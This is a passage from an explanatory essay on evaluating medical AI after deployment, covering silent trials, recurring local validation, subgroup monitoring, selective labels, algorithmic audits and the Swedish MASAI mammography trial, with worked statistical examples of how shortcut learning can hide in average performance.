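Silent trials also tend to be small. The second one included 75 images of obstructed kidneys, only six of them from girls. The model flagged all six, and the paper reports its sensitivity for girls as 100%, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. That interval is far too narrow, since an exact calculation for six successes out of six puts the lower limit at 54%. Even that assumes the six images came from different girls, although the 75 images came from only 28 children. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run of about a month in 2020 that collected 375 X-ray exams, only 38 of which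 were followed by a deterioration within four days. If a model caught 80% of 38 such cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the model's output against the patients' true clinical condition. That check matters for shortcuts because a label taken from routine records can contain the same traces of care as the input. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that silent trials have no formal guidelines.

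### The case for repeated local validation

A model that passes a test once may still fail later, because patients and measurements change. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make this point in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that every hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and keep repeating the test afterwards. Researchers often choose external validation data because they are available, not because they resemble the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. A hospital in Mumbai can learn little from a good result in Boston, and nothing about how its own staff will act on the model's output. Many models also use facts about how a hospital delivers care. Because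 these differ from place to place, Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

One procedure starts with the hospital's past records, moves to a silent trial, and then fine-tunes the model on data from that trial. Software companies already monitor and retrain their models this way.

The hip-fracture model from Adelaide shows why a local test is useful even when an external test gives good results. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested the model on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford. Its AUROC was 0.980, nearly as high as the 0.994 in Adelaide, but the balance between missed fractures and false alarms at the original threshold had shifted substantially. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have started with the wrong threshold.

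#### When the shortcut is stable

Local validation can miss the same shortcut errors as a held-out test. If a hospital's emergency department keeps using the machine that prints a triangle, the triangle will keep predicting pneumonia, and the model will get the same good score each time the hospital repeats the test.

Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture model, for example, did no better than guessing on fully matched patients. Yet yearly validation on ordinary patients would presumably have kept showing the model's usual AUROC of about 0.78, as long as Mount Sinai continued to use its scanners and order X-rays in the same way.

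A shortcut that works at a hospital can still harm some patients there, even if it may do no harm on average. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them fails patients who have no drain, however stable the link between drains and collapsed lungs is.

Fine-tuning on local data could make the problem worse, because the model learns whatever predicts the label locally, including local shortcuts. Youssef and colleagues accept that models with inputs about how care is delivered will not, and perhaps should not, work everywhere. That is reasonable for predicting readmissions, which depend on how a hospital works. But whether a hip is broken doesn't depend on how the hospital works, so a hip fracture model that works at only one hospital should make people suspicious.

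Repeated validation finds a stable shortcut only at the first test after the shortcut stops working. A hospital that validates every January and replaces its X-ray machine in February could rely on a failing model for eleven months. Continuous monitoring can shorten that delay.

### Why averages hide the failure

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 scans a month. Of these, 500 show disease, including 10 from a small subgroup, such as patients with a particular implant. The model finds 90% of diseased cases both inside and outside the subgroup. Then the cue it was using for the subgroup stops working, and it finds six of those 10 cases instead of nine. Sensitivity in the subgroup falls from 90% to 60%, but the total number of cases found falls only from 450 to 447, so overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 89.4%.

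Sensitivity varies by chance from month to month. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

The drop of 0.6 points is less than half of that. If the model also has a specificity of 95%, the hospital's other monthly figures would look like this:

| Monthly figure | Before | After | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
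| Sensitivity, all patients | 90% | 89.4% | 1.3 points |
| Accuracy, all patients | 94.75% | 94.72% | 0.2 points |
| Scans flagged | 925 | 922 | 29 scans |
| Sensitivity, subgroup | 90% | 60% | 9.5 points |

The hospital would need 20 months of data before the drop in overall sensitivity reached two standard errors. By then the model would have missed about 60 extra patients.

Someone who tracked the subgroup separately would find the problem much sooner. If the model's sensitivity there is 90%, it will miss four or more of ten patients in only 1.3% of months. If its sensitivity has fallen to 60%, that will happen in 62% of months, so an alarm set at four misses would have an 85% chance of going off within two months.

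This works only if the hospital knows which group to track. Tracking 100 groups of this size, to cover every group it can think of, would produce more than one false alarm a month. And if nobody records the implant, the hospital can't track the patients who have it.

A shortcut that stops working for every patient should be easier to notice. If the triangle stopped predicting disease, the cue model from the earlier example would go from finding 400 of 500 ill patients a month to finding 25, and staff would probably notice the drop without any statistics.

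#### Watching the inputs

A hospital can also monitor the model's inputs for changes in, for example, the scanner, file format, image brightness or patients' ages. This doesn't require diagnoses, so the hospital can detect a change on the day a new scanner arrives. But it can't tell from a change in the inputs whether the model relied on what changed, and somebody still has to choose what to measure.

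There is little evidence from hospitals. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of medical AI after the development stage, for their review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. They kept 18 of 628 separate records, and only some of those followed a model in live use. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and many concerned radiology. According to the review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) also concluded that research on monitoring is sparse and varied.

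Some of the 18 studies found problems that average performance can hide. A 2024 study by Kore and colleagues found clinically meaningful changes in the data without an obvious fall in average performance. Chi and colleagues found that a model's predicted risks can become inaccurate while it still ranks patients about as well as before. An AUROC wouldn't reveal this because it measures only the ranking. In a 2025 study by Rohren and colleagues, the rate of false positives varied with the manufacturer of the scanner and with faults in the images. The model may have learned a scanner-related shortcut, or some scanners may produce images that are harder to read.

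A 2025 study by Subasri and colleagues linked harmful data shifts to the type of hospital, how patients were admitted, their ages, changes in laboratory tests and the COVID-19 period. Several of these factors reflect how care is organised, which is a common source of shortcuts. But when Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model in real time, without showing its output to clinicians, its performance stayed stable while conditions changed.

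### Outcomes that come late, change or never arrive

The monthly figures above depend on the hospital soon learning which scans showed disease, and often it doesn't. To establish which of 4,577 hips were broken, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues combined X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, and followed patients for at least six months. In breast screening, a missed cancer can take two years to appear. A hospital that waits for such outcomes is judging the model's past performance, and the company may have released a new version since.

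#### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if doctors act on it and prevent the deterioration it predicted. Suppose that a model flags 100 patients as likely to get worse. Without extra care, 40 of them would get worse, as would 20 patients it didn't flag. The model would have flagged 40 of the 60 patients who got worse, a sensitivity of 67%, and 40% of its warnings would be correct. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations, the hospital will record 20 deteriorations among flagged patients and 20 among the others. Sensitivity will appear to have dropped to 50%, and only 20% of the warnings will seem correct, even though the model hasn't changed and 20 patients are better off.

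El Arab and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that successful models appeared to get worse because treatment had changed the outcomes, and that monitoring that allowed for this could prevent harmful retraining. A model retrained on the altered outcomes would learn that the treated patients were at low risk, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective because patients with asthma had received intensive care. So monitoring followed by automatic retraining can create a shortcut that the original model didn't have.

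A model can also look better than it is if doctors order more tests for the patients it flags, because they will then find more disease in those patients than in equally ill patients it did not flag.

#### When a decision hides the right answer

In some fields, the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. This is called the selective labels problem, and lending is the standard example. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan.

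Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans each month and a model refuses 200 of them, including 100 who have recently moved house. In the training data, people who had recently moved defaulted more often, perhaps because most of them had just lost their jobs. These 100 applicants moved for other reasons, and 95 of them would repay. The lender's records show 800 loans, of which 95% are repaid. By that measure the model is excellent, but the measure leaves out the 95 people it wrongly refused. Retraining the model on the lender's own loans adds no evidence about such people, so the error can last indefinitely.

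The lender would notice the opposite error. If the model relied on a cue that didn't predict repayment and approved people who couldn't pay, the lender would see the defaults in its accounts. Monitoring therefore detects shortcuts that make a model too lenient much more easily than shortcuts that make it too strict.

Bail works in the same way. A judge finds out whether a defendant would return to court or be arrested again only if the defendant is released. If a risk model gives high scores to harmless people because of a shortcut, and judges detain them, the data will not show the mistake.

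The lender could solve the problem by approving a random tenth of the applicants whom the model refuses. Over a year, about 120 recent movers would get loans and around 114 would repay, which would make the error obvious. The lender would lose some money on the other refused applicants. Courts can't reasonably release defendants by lottery, but some assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Researchers can then study what happened to people whom a lenient judge released and a strict one would probably have detained. They can't use this method to learn about defendants whom every judge would detain.

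Medicine has a milder form of the problem. Doctors usually follow a positive result with another test, which exposes false positives. But a patient with a negative result goes home, and the hospital learns that the result was wrong only if the patient comes back. The label in the kidney study had this weakness, since a kidney that no surgeon operated on counted as unobstructed.

A limited release can help. El Arab and colleagues describe a staged introduction, studied by Thomas and colleagues in 2023, in which consultants gave cases a second reading and the team tracked patients who came back. Like the lender's random loans, the second reading can supply the right answer for patients whom the model has cleared. It is expensive, but a hospital could limit the cost by sending only a random sample of cleared cases for review. However, a small sample will contain few patients from any rare subgroup.

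### Investigating individual errors

When monitoring or a complaint turns up errors, someone has to work out what they have in common. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure for this, adapted from earlier work by Raji and colleagues on auditing AI in general. Developers or hospitals can use it before or after deployment. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the model is for, who will use it and how it should improve care.
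2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from patient to decision and list what could go wrong at each point. They rank each risk by its severity, its likely frequency and, where possible, how easily staff would detect it.
3. **Collecting material.** They gather test data, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if the company allows it, the model.
4. **Testing.** They review the errors one by one, compare subgroups and try altered or unusually difficult inputs.
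5. **Reflection.** They decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the model, and plan the next audit.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues carried out such an audit on the Adelaide hip-fracture model. The model made ten errors on 400 X-rays (2.5%) and outperformed the five radiologists it was compared with. A radiologist who reviewed every error noticed that abnormal bones kept appearing, for example in patients with Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The auditors then labelled all the hips with abnormal bones or joints and found that the model was wrong about half of them.

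An average error rate would not have revealed this pattern, and no database recorded the feature behind it. But the model made only ten errors in total, so an observed error rate of 50% means there were at most 20 such hips, and the true rate could be well above or below that. The auditors also measured the rate in the same X-rays in which they had noticed the pattern, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Liu and colleagues say that auditors should confirm such findings in a larger sample. It is also unclear whether the model took a shortcut, because a deformed bone may simply look like a broken one.

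The auditors scored the severity and frequency of each risk from 1 to 4. They didn't score ease of detection because most of the risks were so hard for staff to detect in the existing workflow that they would have received much the same score.

Liu and colleagues define errors broadly, including correct outputs that clearly result from flawed reasoning, because such reasoning makes future errors likely. That definition covers every shortcut that still works. However, the audit's main method is to review cases in which the output was wrong, and a working shortcut produces few of them. To find one, auditors also have to examine correct outputs, for example by checking whether nearly all the patients in whom a model found a collapsed lung had chest drains.

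They also treat access to the full training data as a low priority, since a deep network makes few errors on the data it learned from. This makes sense for an auditor who is collecting errors, but less so for one who suspects a shortcut, because the link between cue and label is often easiest to see in the training data.

Once the hospital has found the pattern, it can respond in several ways. If the side markers on X-rays mislead a model, staff can standardise or remove them. If staff can identify a group of at-risk patients beforehand, the hospital can send their scans to a radiologist instead. Liu and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital will switch the model off. However, an overall minimum would not protect a small group, as the monthly figures show.

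They leave open who should do all this. An auditor needs to understand both medicine and machine learning, and few clinicians have that training.

### Can a trial make up for not knowing how a model works?

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if it were enough to show that patients do better with the model. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), defends roughly that view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood, but they rely on evidence that both drugs work. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so an explanation can be a worse guide than a good trial. If careful tests show that an opaque model is accurate, insisting on a readable but less accurate one could harm patients.

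Randomised trials also avoid two of the problems described above. The control group shows what happens without the model, so a treatment that prevents the predicted outcome counts in the model's favour. If researchers follow every patient, they also learn what happened to those the model cleared. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 such trials, of which 70 (81%) reported positive results on their main measure.

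#### The Swedish mammography trial

One of the largest of these trials is MASAI, which tested AI in breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

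The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include cancers that screening missed.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and describes the results as fewer missed cancers. However, the fall in interval cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse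 by this measure, and perhaps better.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Based on the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards, so some of the extra cancers might have caused no symptoms for years.

These good results hold whether or not the AI uses a shortcut. If it had relied on one that failed many women, interval cancers should have increased. But even a trial this large could miss a shortcut that fails a small group. A group making up 1% of the women would have about 530 members in each arm and, at the standard rate, about one interval cancer. If a shortcut doubled that rate, the group would have about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and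 breast density, but those groups are large and recorded, so the finding doesn't rule out failures in small or unrecorded groups.

The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Its results are much weaker evidence for letting the AI read some mammograms alone.

#### Are models like drugs?

Liu and colleagues point out that a drug has the same chemical structure for every patient and only the patients' responses vary, whereas a model's output depends on every detail of its input. The model can't distinguish details caused by disease from those caused by the scanner. A drug trial in Sweden is informative about patients in Kansas because their bodies work in much the same way. But a shortcut depends on how a hospital prints markers, orders tests and assigns patients to machines, and these practices can be completely different in Kansas.

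Kwong and colleagues' kidney model supports this reply. Its AUROC fell to 0.50 because of a change in file format, which has nothing to do with the infants' kidneys. A change in file format could not stop aspirin from relieving pain. This difference between models and drugs isn't limited to models that use shortcuts, because the kidney model probably didn't use one.

Drugs also depend on local conditions, so the contrast with models is one of degree. An antibiotic that works in one city may fail in another where bacteria have become resistant, and a drug that needs regular blood tests is more dangerous in a clinic that can't provide them. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval because trials miss rare ones. And a model that detects hip fractures from the fracture line itself might carry over to new hospitals nearly as reliably as a drug does.

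With an opaque model, nobody knows how much of its performance depends on signs of disease and how much on the scanner. Doctors who prescribe a drug without knowing how it works can at least assume that it acts on something in the body and look for patients whose bodies differ, but those who use an opaque model don't know which differences to look for. A trial of the model at one hospital is therefore good evidence for that hospital while its machines and routines stay the same, but weaker evidence for other hospitals than a drug trial of the same size would be.

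Researchers can narrow the gap between trials and everyday use by running trials at hospitals with different equipment and by specifying the software version, scanner and image format they tested, much as a drug's label specifies the dose. A hospital that changes one of these would then know that the trial no longer fully covers its setup. This doesn't help when the change is in a condition nobody thought to record.

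No one can repeat a trial of 100,000 women every time a hospital buys a scanner. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive and recommends silent trials to test how a model performs under natural changes before it affects care. The drug argument allows for such checks, and London co-wrote *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), which calls the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap.
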